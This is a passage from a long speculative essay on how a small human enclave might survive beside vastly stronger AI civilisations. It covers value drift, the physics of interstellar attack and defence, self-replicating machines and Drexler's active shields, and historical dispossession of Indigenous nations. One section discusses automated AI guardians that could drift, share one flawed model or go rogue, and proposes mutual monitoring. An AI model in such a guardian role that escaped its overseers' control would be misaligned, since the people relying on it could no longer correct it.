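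A third objection is that traits such as cooperation might be habits that an AI keeps only while they are useful, as people keep a way of organising a calendar until they find a better one. An AI that cooperated for this reason would stop just as easily, and the commenter who raised the objection did not count such an arrangement as friendship. Millidge mostly agreed with a broader comment that neither competition nor freedom from it reliably produces goodness. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and he granted that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans or lead to values we would call good. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect that the rivals would have a civilisation than that they would be kind to the enclave.

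Carlsmith considers each good separately and reaches a mixed verdict. A locust would be intelligent, because it has to build spaceships and outthink its competitors. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, a locust world would also contain a lot of consciousness. He is less sure about pleasure. He doubts that efficient design brings beauty with it, since missiles are not very beautiful, and he notes that creatures who cooperate with their equals are often cruel to the weak. Such a world might at least stay varied, and he suggests that people could come to see it as they see wild nature, with both good and bad in it. He still thinks the chance of something terrible is too high to let competition run unchecked.

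### Copying without mistakes

All this selection needs variation. Spiegelman's strands shrank because copying sometimes left pieces out. Software can avoid such errors, which is why Shulman expected the Eudaimonians' probes to mutate so rarely. Before starting a copied mind, a computer can calculate a 256-bit checksum, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and run the copy only if its checksum matches the original's. The chance that random damage leaves the checksum unchanged is about one in 10^77. Bostrom adds that designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that almost any random change would destroy it instead of producing a variant. Machines built like this would hardly mutate, whether they belonged to the enclave or to the locusts.

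But Bostrom points out that even perfectly copied minds can change as they learn, grow up and pick up new ideas. They can also swap mental modules or add new abilities, and the combinations may behave in ways nobody predicted. Competition gives them reasons to take the risk. Shulman warns that if some alteration made emulations more productive but might also change their values, groups that refused it could fall below subsistence. Bostrom thinks that preventing every such change might require a frozen society without experiment or self-improvement, which he considers undesirable in itself. Even that would fail if some members already wanted nothing except to multiply, because exact copying would preserve their values too.

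The enclave's rivals would also have trouble preserving their values. Millidge notes that an AI spread around one star cannot closely direct a probe around another, because each exchange takes years. The AI has to rely on the probe to keep the same values as it learns, and may not send the probe if it expects those values to drift too far. He concludes that the rate of drift limits how large a realm with one set of values can become. An enclave might then be surrounded by many realms that disagreed with each other, and have more potential allies than if a single power controlled the galaxy.

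Bostrom tentatively proposed safety pacts for minds that want to keep learning. Before altering herself, an emulation would appoint someone she trusts, perhaps an unaltered copy of herself, who could undo the change within a set time if it had made her someone she would not have wanted to be. The pact works only if the overseer's values do not drift as well. Shulman's saved states could provide an overseer who wakes with the same values every time, but she would not remember the cases she had already judged.

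## Physical calculations of attack and defence between stars

Hanson and Sandberg both assume that a settled star is hard to take. Whether they are right depends on how much energy it takes to destroy a settlement from light years away, compared with how much it takes to protect one. Millidge made this comparison in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), and Rob Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 for the organisation 80,000 Hours.

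Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has already invented everything useful. He concludes that the attacker would need far more resources than the defender, though he warns that he is not a physicist.

We can't assume this conclusion holds for an enclave with one star. Millidge's galaxies are equal and very far apart, while the enclave's rivals are perhaps ten light years away and may have billions of times its resources.

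### A war between galaxies

The first weapon is a laser. Millidge estimates that collectors around every star in Andromeda could power beams with a combined output of 10^35 watts, all aimed at a single point. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, so the beams would do it in two thousandths of a second. (Millidge's answer, ten microseconds, doesn't follow from his figures.) The victims would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attackers see each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beams take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star will be by then, but not where a habitat will be if it occasionally fires its engines.

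The second weapon is a projectile moving at perhaps 90% of the speed of light, which needs no explosive because the collision releases so much energy. It can look for its target on the way in and steer. It is also slower than light, so a defender at distance *d* who sees the launch has

warning = d/v − d/c

before it arrives, where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. From Andromeda this is about 280,000 years. The defender doesn't have to destroy the projectile, either. Lasers can blind its sensors and push it slightly sideways, and since space is nearly empty, it will then probably hit nothing.

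Invasion fleets are the least effective form of attack. They have to carry fuel to slow down, and while braking they would point their exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years, making surprise unlikely. Any attackers who survived would face an entire industrial civilisation, with their nearest help at least 2.5 million light years away.

Millidge therefore advises defenders to move away from stars and planets. They could draw hydrogen out of their stars and use it to fuel billions of mobile habitats on irregular orbits. This wastes some energy and slows communication, but attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The defenders would also want telescopes far outside the galaxy, hidden spare factories, and weapons that could survive a first strike. An attacker would probably use more resources overcoming these defences than it would gain from the galaxy,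 so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by not attacking.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge's lasers would spread out too much. The spot that a beam makes has a radius of

r = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / mirror width

A beam of one-micron infrared light sent from Andromeda by a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot with a radius of 29 million kilometres, but Millidge wanted a few hundred kilometres. Shrinking the radius to 300 kilometres would take a mirror about 0.6 AU wide (an AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The critique's figure of hundreds or thousands of AU is far too high. Synchronised emitters around one star could span 0.6 AU, though much of their light would miss the spot because of the gaps between them.

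Even with the blurred beam's 10^35 watts spread over a circle 29 million kilometres in radius, the Earth would receive enough energy in about 13 hours to blow the planet apart.

### The same weapons from ten light years

From ten light years, the same mirror makes a spot only 115 kilometres in radius. If a rival put 1% of a Sun-like star's output into the beam, the light in the spot would be more than twice as intense as the blurred beam from the whole of Andromeda. In 16 minutes, the beam would deliver as much energy as it takes to boil the Earth's oceans. A single mirror would melt under that much power, so the rival would need something like a million of them, but they would take up only a tiny part of a Dyson swarm. Aiming would be easy, because astronomers can already predict where the Earth will be in ten years.

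As a projectile's speed increases, the warning time shrinks from 280,000 years to 1.1 years, and to 37 days at 99% of light speed. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that distance generally protects people, since someone on Mars has months to move out of the way of a missile from Earth. This protection doesn't extend to a planet, which can't move out of the way however long the warning.

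Launching projectiles would also take little of a star's energy. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge estimates that launching trillions of 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output for a few thousand years. These probes are meant for settlement, but each would carry as much kinetic energy as 1.4 million megatons of TNT. Launching a million of them would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 15 seconds. The launcher might be hundreds of AU long and therefore hard to hide, but the enclave could not tell from its length whether the neighbours meant to settle distant galaxies or to attack.

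Dust helps the defender somewhat. At this speed, hitting a gram of it releases as much energy as about 28 kilotons of TNT, and Millidge suggests scattering dust along likely lines of attack. Gwern objects in *Colder Wars* that shattering a billion tons of ice heading for New York doesn't reduce the mass heading there. That is true if the ice shatters shortly before impact. But if it breaks up a year before, fragments drifting sideways at one metre per second will be over 30,000 kilometres off course when they arrive, and will miss the Earth.

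Short distances help invasion fleets most of all, because the ships can travel slowly and so need much less fuel to stop. A ship whose engine expels exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light must begin braking with about 2.5 million times its arrival mass if it is travelling at 90% of light speed, but only 2.7 times its arrival mass if it is travelling at 10%. At 10% of light speed, ships from Andromeda would take 25 million years to arrive, but ships from ten light years away would take a century. The enclave might see them coming for 90 of those years, and reinforcements could follow at any time. Smaller machines might slip in unnoticed and multiply, though this raises other engineering problems.

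Millidge accepts that distance matters this much. He thinks that in a conflict between neighbouring solar systems, the defender keeps only a small advantage, and only if it disperses in the same way.

### Hiding from a nearby star

If a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, it will be about 630,000 kilometres from where its attackers expect it after 20 years, the time light takes to cross ten light years and return. The beam is only 230 kilometres across, but the attackers can sweep it over every place the habitat might be.

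Suppose that destroying a habitat takes 10 billion joules per square metre, enough to vaporise about 15 centimetres of steel. If the attackers know only that it is somewhere in a circle of radius *R*, they need

E = πR² × 10^10 joules

to be sure of hitting it once. The table gives the time this takes from ten light years away.

| Where the habitat might be | Using 1% of one Sun-like star | Using all the output of ten such stars |
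|---|---|---|
| Within 630,000 km of its expected position (speed change of 1 m/s) | 54 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Within 63 million km (100 m/s) | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Anywhere within 50 AU of its star | 15,000 years | 15 years |
| Anywhere within 50,000 AU | 15 billion years | 15 million years |

Changing a habitat's velocity by one metre per second is therefore almost useless against a neighbour that has a Dyson swarm. A change of a hundred metres per second is better, and for a habitat of a million tonnes it takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in an hour and a half. The attackers would need nearly four days of a star's entire output to counter it. The defender uses far less energy than the attackers, but a rival with a star to spare could still supply the energy it needs.

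The enclave would do much better to scatter its people through the outer solar system. The anonymous critique objects that scattered habitats would still be visible, because they give off as much heat as crowded ones. A rival detecting that heat would see only where each habitat was ten years ago, but it could search around those positions instead of sweeping the whole region. The longest times in the table therefore apply only if there are many thousands of habitats or they can move a long way.

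Millidge's two galaxies are much safer because they are much larger. With 10^35 watts, Andromeda would need about two billion years to sweep the Milky Way once.

People living 50,000 AU from the Sun would give up a good deal. The Sun would look like a bright star, so they would depend on fusion for energy and have to grow forests under lamps. Those who stayed on Earth would rely on their neighbours not to attack. An enclave could keep Earth as its home and send some of its people that far out with copies of everything it needed to start again. Its values might then survive even if an attack destroyed most of what it cared about.

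### How large an advantage would cancel the defence?

Pushing a projectile off course takes far less energy than launching it. If the defender uses only the pressure of light, the ratio of the attacker's energy to the defender's is

edge = (1 − 1/γ) × c / u

where *u* is the sideways speed the defender must give the projectile, and γ, which measures the effects of relativity, is 2.29 at 90% of light speed. The projectile's mass cancels out.

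The critique considers a billion-kilogram projectile one light hour from a target 100 kilometres across. The projectile will arrive in 4,000 seconds, so the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres per second to make it miss. The critique objects that this would take about 2 × 10^19 joules, or ten days of humanity's present energy use, so it is hardly the low-energy nudge Millidge described. But launching the projectile took about 10^26 joules, so the defender has an energy advantage of nearly seven million to one.

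Two things reduce the defender's advantage. First, the projectile follows closely behind its own light. If the defender first sees it a light hour away, only 210 seconds are left by the time that light has arrived and a laser beam has reached the projectile, so the push must be 19 times as strong. Second, if the target is the Earth, the projectile must miss by at least 6,400 kilometres instead of 100, which requires a push another 64 times as strong. Together these reduce the advantage to about 5,600 to one. Sensors further out would restore much of it, because doubling the distance at which the defender first sees the projectile halves the push needed.

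Suppose the enclave uses a tenth of its star's output for defence, and its rivals use 1% of the output of each of their stars for attack. With the larger defensive advantage, the rivals would need about 68 million stars to overwhelm the enclave, less than a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy. With the smaller advantage, they would need 56,000, roughly the number within 150 light years of the Sun.

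These simplified calculations assume that launchers and lasers waste no energy, that the defender tracks every projectile, and that no projectile steers back on course or is a decoy. Better lasers could help the defender by boiling material off one side of a projectile, which pushes it much harder than light alone.

They also assume that tens of thousands of stars attack together. The attackers would have centuries to plan, so they could time their projectiles to arrive at once, but they would have to share the same goal for that long. If values drift as much from star to star as Millidge expects, the enclave may only have to hold off one or two neighbours at a time, and an advantage of 5,600 to one would be more than enough for that. A single government ruling the galaxy is therefore much more dangerous to an enclave than many rival powers, unless that government protects it.

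### Would conquest pay?

An attacker that wants only the Earth's share of sunlight gains very little by burning an enclave off the Earth. A rival that already surrounds the Sun with collectors could take that sunlight by moving a few of them. Suppose instead that the enclave owns the Sun and its whole output, and the rival is at another star.

If everyone in the enclave lives on Earth, an attacker could boil the oceans with about ten seconds of the Sun's output, and the winner could then collect that output for billions of years. If the inhabitants have scattered to 50 AU, one full sweep of that region takes about 146 years of a Sun-like star's output. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what else the rival could do with the energy. If the rival could get a 1% annual return by investing it elsewhere, the star's permanent output would be worth only 100 years of output today, so even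 a certain victory would be a net loss. With a 0.1% return, it would be worth 1,000 years of output, far more than the attack uses.

Slow growth might make a neighbour more trustworthy, but it would also make a long, resource-intensive siege more attractive. An enclave should worry about neighbours that have nowhere left to expand, even if they have been peaceful for a million years.

The enclave could make an attack less profitable by retaliating. If its neighbour uses a Dyson swarm, the collectors are on predictable orbits and may be as thin as foil. If 10 million joules per square metre is enough to ruin them, the enclave could use 1% of the Sun's output to sweep a swarm one AU in radius in about two days. Losing one swarm would matter little to a rival with a million stars, but the threat might deter the neighbour that depends on it.

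Everyone else would also see a war. Wiblin notes that this might bring in third parties, and that an attacker with a specific complaint could probably get what it wanted with fewer resources by trading. Both points help an enclave, provided some outsider cares about it or fears the attacker.

Millidge's main exception is an attacker that hates the defender and doesn't mind losing resources. A locust might not mind losing resources in a siege, because it likes to burn them, though it doesn't hate anyone. It would still have to prefer the siege to racing after empty stars.

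### The case for striking first

*Colder Wars* is much more pessimistic. Gwern argues that early Cold War strategists were tempted to strike first because nuclear attacks could come from anywhere, were devastating, and left almost no time or means to stop them. He thinks all of this is worse in space, where there are no mountain passes to guard and an attacker could blacken an asteroid with soot to make it hard to see.

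Fear of retaliation kept the Cold War from turning into a nuclear war, but deterrence depends on knowing whom to blame. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its isotopes. If somebody secretly diverted a comet from the outer solar system towards the Earth, investigators could learn from the wreckage only where the comet came from. An attacker could even take an object from one star system and throw it at another, so that the victim retaliated against the wrong people. Gwern concludes that deterrence will fail and that everyone will have reason to attack first.

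He also gives several reasons to doubt this. Defenders on a planet can see ships from very far away, dig in hundreds of metres deep, and cool their lasers with the oceans. He thinks telescopes linked to a large laser would beat any plausible fleet. An asteroid with its own lasers might do better than a fleet, because it only has to last until it hits, and he is unsure whether it would beat the defenders.

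The untraceable comet is also slow. It would take about 45 years to fall from 40 AU to the inner solar system, so an enclave that tracked large objects in its territory would have decades to push it aside. Projectiles near light speed leave much less time, but they need a launcher that neighbours could probably see, so an attacker using them would struggle to stay anonymous.

Fear should matter most when two powers are about equal and each could destroy the other. A rival with a million stars can survive the loss of one, so it has little reason to strike a small enclave out of fear. If the enclave struck first, it would almost certainly be destroyed in return. Gwern's argument therefore applies best to the early period, when the enclave and its rival are similar in size and each occupies only a few planets.

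Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, reaches a similar conclusion through military theory. On Earth, defenders benefit from nearby supplies, hiding places and fortifications, while an offensive tends to run out of strength. Kleitz argues that space is too open and remote to give defenders these advantages, so the best defence is an immediate counterattack. He adds that this does not make war inevitable, since states can use deterrence and arms control.

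Much of this depends on distance. Two countries fighting over satellites are both far from their supplies, in military terms, while in a war between stars only the attacker is. Even near Earth, dispersal may be changing the balance. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites, a small present-day version of Millidge's fog, now favour the defender.

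The 80% estimate for defence dominance is the judgement of one commenter on Carlsmith's talk. The commenter reasons that whoever arrives first can protect a star with a small fraction of its resources, because attackers have to send everything so far. But the commenter also sees a serious counterargument in that the most efficient structures may be too large and fragile to dodge, and the enclave would then have to choose between productivity and safety. Another reader complained that the estimate came with no real support. Based on the calculations above, the answer appears to differ for a planet, a swarm and a cloud of habitats, so a single percentage is of limited use to an enclave.

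### Dangers that no defence would stop

Some disasters would make the balance between attack and defence irrelevant. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists dangers that could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy. One is vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without warning. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone also lists self-replicating weapons and, if it turns out to be possible, faster-than-light travel.

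Stone argues that the risk of disaster grows with the number of settled stars. Suppose that each of 100 billion settled stars has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of setting off vacuum decay. The chance for the whole galaxy is then nearly 10% per century, and a disaster is more likely than not within 700 years. Spreading out protects people from asteroids, which strike one place at a time, but it also adds places where somebody could make a fatal mistake or carry out a threat.

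Nobody knows whether the dangers are real. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate put the chance that agents could cause something like vacuum decay at about 40%, and considered the two estimates consistent because an attacker gains no territory by destroying everything. In 2026 Stone's confidence that such galaxy-wide dangers exist and could destroy a galactic civilisation ranged from 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". In the 2025 post, Stone expected attackers to have the advantage in ordinary war between stars, but a year later thought basic physics favoured defenders.

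Readers of the 2025 post raised other doubts. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that physics can permit something nobody could build. We can calculate how a black hole of 10^100 kilograms would behave, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms. Sharmake thought that most items on the list either could be defended against or depended on shaky physics. Buck expected people to send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law.

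Jelle Donders suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light might escape any disaster. Dan Keys replied that their speeds don't simply add. If two probes leave in opposite directions at 70% of light speed, their speed relative to each other is 94% of light speed, so a disaster moving at light speed can still catch them. Donders then thought that only a thin shell of travellers at the outer edge might survive, and even they would have to keep fleeing. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant groups of galaxies off from each other, but it won't separate an enclave from the rest of its own galaxy.

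An enclave would rely on outsiders to prevent vacuum decay, and nearly all of them would want to, because they would die too. But they would have the same reason to worry about the enclave. If one star's energy is enough to destroy the galaxy, outsiders can't safely ignore what happens at any star, however small and peaceful its population. They might insist on inspections or limit how much energy the enclave could use.

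Another commenter, Aviel Parrack, suggested a moral reason for outsiders to interfere. If defenders nearly always win, a civilisation that tortures its inhabitants is as safe from outsiders as one that treats them well. People who expected to find such places might not want any star to be impregnable. An enclave that wanted to be left alone would have to let its neighbours see enough to know that it was neither building a doomsday device nor torturing its inhabitants, but that information would also help them aim weapons at it.

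## Engineering estimates of defence against self-replicating machines

An enclave that could push every large projectile off course might still fail to detect a machine the size of a dust grain. If the machine could copy itself, it could build weapons and reinforcements from whatever it landed on instead of carrying them. The defenders' main problem would be finding it in time.

### What such a machine would need

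A self-replicating machine needs materials, energy, instructions for building the copy and a way to shed waste heat. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, considered machines made largely of diamond-like carbon. "Ecophagy" is his word for machines eating the biosphere, commonly called grey goo. Living things would be a better source of carbon and energy than rock, because they are about 23% carbon and can burn, while the Earth's crust is only about 0.03% carbon and offers almost no usable energy. Shortages of other elements could slow copying, and in the designs Freitas examined, the scarcity of sulphur could make it up to 41 times slower.

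As of late 2026, nobody is known to have built a machine that gathers its own materials and assembles a working copy of itself. Microscopes can push single atoms into place, but that is very far from self-replication. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* calls this level of nanotechnology "likely still many years off". Some scientists doubt the whole idea. A review by Open Philanthropy names the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society as critics of Eric Drexler, the engineer who made it famous. Drexler replied that they had misunderstood him, and that he had never proposed a machine that could make every possible object.

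Freitas's results are untested calculations. He used measured values for the amount of carbon in living things and the heat the Earth radiates, but the machines' copying speeds and energy needs come mostly from Drexler's theoretical designs.

### The race to notice

Freitas estimates that the smallest machine able to eat living matter would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms and perhaps copy itself in 100 seconds. Suppose one escapes and nothing limits it except the supply of carbon. The biosphere has enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines, which takes 109 doublings, or three hours. (Freitas gets just over two hours, because he lets each new part start work before the copy is finished.)

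For most of that time there is almost nothing to see. After 65 minutes all the machines together weigh about a milligram, and after 115 minutes about a tonne. The last 40 doublings take little more than an hour and turn that tonne into more than a trillion tonnes. In general,

warning = T × log₂(M / m)

where *T* is the doubling time, *m* is the mass at which somebody notices and *M* is the mass at which it is too late. A detector that notices a gram instead of a tonne is a million times more sensitive, but it gains only 20 doublings, or 33 minutes. Slower copying helps much more. If each doubling took a day, the less sensitive detector would give 40 days' warning and the better one 60.

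Defenders would need to act quickly as well as notice quickly. Freitas gives a condition for holding the machines' numbers steady with defensive machines that don't copy themselves:

D / R ≥ t / T

Here *D* and *R* are the masses of defenders and replicators, *t* is how long a defender takes to find and disable one replicator, and *T* is how long a replicator takes to copy itself. If *t* is 10 seconds and *T* is 100 seconds, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. Freitas expects *t* to be much shorter than *T*, since breaking a machine is easier than building one. That seems right for disabling a replicator, but finding one might take far longer, and nobody has measured either time.

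### How heat limits speed and stealth

Freitas's most useful result is that the heat released by building new machines would greatly slow their replication. He assumes that each kilogram of new machine takes about 100 million joules to build. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Even if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about 12 days. At higher temperatures, they would start to boil and burn the biomass they consume.

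The early doublings produce too little heat for this limit to matter. In a case where the Earth warms by 19°C, a single machine's descendants could reach about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter, in under three hours before the limit takes effect. The last 17 doublings then take seven months.

A tonne of machines copying every 100 seconds would give off about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station, so an infrared satellite should detect them if they are all in one place. The defenders would then have about 43 minutes before the one tonne became 50 million tonnes. If *t* is a tenth of *T*, they could stop the population from growing with 100 kilograms of defensive machines at the start of those 43 minutes, but would need five million tonnes by the end. Freitas is right that 20 months is plenty of warning for people who already have a defence, but it would be very little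 time to invent one.

Freitas calculates that plants regrow fast enough to replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year, so machines built to work very slowly to avoid detection might make no progress. Slightly faster ones would take many years to consume the biomass, during which people could find them by examining soil and water samples.

An enclave with much more advanced neighbours can't rely on the heat limit, though. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the energy needed a thousandfold. The last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, and a tonne of machines would give off only a megawatt. Freitas knew of no design that could do this and expected early machines to be no more efficient than living cells, but a galaxy-spanning economy would have later ones. Heat also gives little warning of an attacker who wants only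 to kill the inhabitants, because this would take far fewer machines than eating the biosphere.

### What the defenders would have to watch

Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, direct sampling of land, sea and air, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, though not on simulating them.

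Sampling matters because some machines might not touch the biosphere until late. Freitas considers machines multiplying on the seabed. He thinks thermometers could detect them when they totalled about 20,000 tonnes worldwide, before they had used a billionth of the carbon available in the ocean. He also considers airborne machines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. If observers first noticed these when they covered 1% of the sky, the machines would block out the Sun 3.5 hours later. Dust monitors that could recognise them at a hundred-millionth of full cover would extend the warning to 14 hours. But Freitas's proposed defence, an 88,000-tonne fleet of small machines released from about a million sites, takes 24 hours to filter the atmosphere once, so the sky would go dark before the first pass was complete. The defenders could still catch up, because the airborne machines would by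 then be shading each other and could no longer multiply exponentially.

Much closer inspection is possible in principle. Freitas calculates that it would take about 10^21 machines to visit every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year and spend 100 seconds on each. Together, the machines would fit into a cube ten metres across and use ten gigawatts. Inspecting every cell in a human body daily would take about a hundred billion machines per person. The energy needed is trivial, but many people would refuse to live in a place where machines regularly enter every living cell.

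The Foresight chapter explains that this monitoring is much more intrusive than nuclear inspection. Ordinary people have no private use for uranium, so inspectors can look for it without learning much about anyone's life. To detect dangerous molecular machines, they would have to watch what happens at the molecular scale in small laboratories full of general-purpose equipment.

An enclave that held a whole solar system would have to watch its asteroids and comets too. Distance from the Sun would help by slowing solar-powered machines. At 50 AU, sunlight is 2,500 times weaker than at the Earth, so a machine that could copy itself in an hour near the Earth would need over three months, and a hundred doublings would take nearly 30 years. Distance would not slow a machine with its own fusion reactor in this way.

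### Sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) contains the best-known plan for living with replicators. It proposes that researchers experiment inside sealed laboratories about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors around that space would trigger the destruction of everything inside if they detected an attempt to break in or out. Only information could leave. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. Outside the laboratories, people would use machines that could make only approved products and could copy themselves only a fixed number of times or not at all.

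Drexler thought these measures would only buy time, because somebody would eventually build dangerous replicators independently. He also thought that no fixed wall could keep out a large, organised attack. His long-term answer was the active shield, a standing network of defensive machines that would patrol a territory, recognise hostile replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria.

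He argued that such shields should be possible because living things have defended themselves against replicators for a billion years. A weakness of the comparison with immune systems is that a species survives if its immune defences save enough individuals to carry on, whereas an enclave on one planet might not survive a single failure.

Later work made accidents look less likely. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't require free-living replicators. A fixed factory could make most of what people wanted, including another factory, while depending on purified chemicals and instructions from outside. Production could still double repeatedly, but a broken factory couldn't replicate on its own. Somebody would have to build a free-living replicator on purpose, which would be difficult.

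This is reassuring about clumsy neighbours but less so about hostile ones. Phoenix and Drexler warned that the same factories could make ordinary weapons in huge quantities. A mailing-list reply to Freitas, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, had made a similar point in 2000. It predicted that the first military uses would be superior jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, long before microscopic machines fought each other, and argued that Freitas's imagined battles were too simple for a real arms race.

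### Could an enclave ban the machines and still have a shield?

An enclave that banned molecular machines could still use satellites, thermometers and soil samples to detect an attack, perhaps within minutes, but it would have almost nothing to fight with. Freitas says that adequate defences need nanotechnology "of comparable sophistication" to the threat. Drexler called local bans on this research a form of unilateral disarmament. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle add that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups working on defence.

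Owning some of the technology might not be enough to protect an enclave. Drexler points out that a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system, so dangerous replicators will probably become possible before shields do. He expected people to get through this period safely only if a trustworthy group was in the lead and used its temporary military superiority to stop opponents from catching up. Its shields would then have to stop only what someone could secretly gather inside the protected territory, not an attack backed by "half a solar system". An enclave beside a larger and faster-growing economy would lack that lead and could face such an attack. Its shield might stop a stray speck or a small group of saboteurs, but Drexler's argument gives no reason to think it could stop a rival that kept sending more machines.

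A defence would also need to keep up with the threat, and Drexler warned that a lag of one day could be fatal. By his estimate, a factory could make its own mass in 1,000 seconds, so it could double 86 times in a day if it had enough materials and energy. A lag would be less dangerous if technology approached its physical limits and everyone had the same designs. Drexler hoped that automated engineers working a million times faster than people could explore those limits in advance and produce a shield against every possible threat.

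Without molecular machines and strong AI, the enclave's people are in the position of Alexander's walled gardeners. If they acquire both, they need engineers, secret research and constant surveillance, and whoever controls the shield could control everyone under it. Drexler feared that states with such tools could watch and drug their populations, or discard people they no longer needed, and an enclave founded to escape that kind of world might reproduce it for the sake of security.

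Outsiders could run the shield instead. Drexler proposed an automatic space defence that would shoot at any mass launch of missiles and would be unable to tell which side had fired them. He compared it to a mountain range that protects the people on both sides. An enclave could accept such protection without building anything, but it would have to trust the builders.

### Trusted guardians

Another reply is that the enclave's people could leave defence to automated guardians and live as simply as they liked. Drexler gives some support for this. Villagers have used yeast, seeds and goats for thousands of years without understanding their molecular machinery, and he saw no reason people couldn't live a nearly stone-age life among artificial "plants" and "animals" that fed and healed them. A shield could likewise work without anyone thinking about it.

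This assumes that somebody can build guardians that stay loyal after the people they serve no longer understand them, and present AI agents are not reliable enough for that. It also assumes that the guardians can improve themselves as fast as the rivals' weapons improve while keeping the same goals.

The guardians might also attack the wrong things. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. A novelist writing for Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" because they would put weapons of mass destruction under the control of non-human minds. The Foresight chapter adds that human soldiers sometimes refuse a criminal order, but an automatic system would not hesitate unless its designers built it to. It proposes a shield of many parts that monitor each other because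 any of them could go wrong. If one did, the others could gather enough force to stop it.

How well this would work depends on whether the parts fail independently. Drexler imagines a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, and with ten it lasts more than ten million. But ten cables with the same hidden flaw might all snap on the same day. If every guardian descends from one AI model and shares its misunderstanding of what the enclave wants, extra guardians add very little safety. Drexler recommends using several different designs, so the enclave would need several independent design teams or suppliers, at least at the start.

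The people in the enclave would also have trouble knowing whether their protection still worked, because guardians that had failed a century ago might look exactly like guardians that had never faced an attack. The enclave could test them by releasing harmless decoys and counting how many they caught. Someone would have to make the decoys and check the count without relying on the guardians, so even people who wanted nothing to do with molecular machines would need a few neighbours who understood them.

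## The historical record of communities beside stronger neighbours

Many communities have depended on protectors they could not control, as the people behind an automated shield would. The cases below were chosen to show what ended each community or kept it alive. They are not a random sample, so they can show how an enclave fails or survives but not how often. They also favour survivors, because many communities that vanished left few records.

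Political scientists ran into this bias when they tried to count states. As Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* explains, a widely used register lists only 23 states for 1820, because a country had to host senior diplomats from both Britain and France to qualify. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, who dropped that rule, count about 219. Their *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (2020) lists 120 newly added states, including the Benin Empire, Frankfurt and several kingdoms on Bali. All have an end date, the latest in 1944. Some merged with their neighbours and a few, such as Fiji, later regained independence, but a historian who used only the older register would miss many states that did not last.

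### Land taken by settlers

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical lands of Indigenous nations in the contiguous United States with the lands they hold now. The nations once had a documented presence across about 7 million square kilometres. They now have recognised land in about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. The fall is 98.9% if land shared by several nations is counted once for each. About 42% of the nations have no recognised land, and half of the others hold 0.4% or less of their former area.

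These figures are rough. Historical lands are mapped by whole counties, which could exaggerate what a single nation once held, while gaps in the records probably hide other losses. Neither problem could account for much of a fall this large.

Settlers took much of the land under their own laws. The Dawes Act of 1887 split reservations into family plots and opened much of the rest to outsiders. Farrell and colleagues cite a common estimate that Indigenous nations lost 90 million acres this way. Many families later lost their plots through sales or unpaid taxes, much like the landowner in the earlier example who lost his food supply as his property tax rose.

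Governments tended to move Native nations to land that settlers did not want at the time. Farrell and colleagues find that present-day tribal lands are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas than the nations' historical lands. But some of this land later turned out to be valuable. When oil made the Osage of Oklahoma rich in the 1920s, courts put white guardians in charge of many Osage fortunes, and outsiders murdered at least two dozen people for their shares of the oil income.

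The Cherokee tried to protect themselves by copying their neighbours. By 1828 they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper in their own script. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. But Georgia wanted the land for cotton and gold, and President Andrew Jackson, who supported removal, did not enforce the ruling. A small Cherokee faction signed a treaty giving up the territory despite the objections of the elected government, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee west. Thousands died during the removal.

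### Japan joins the race

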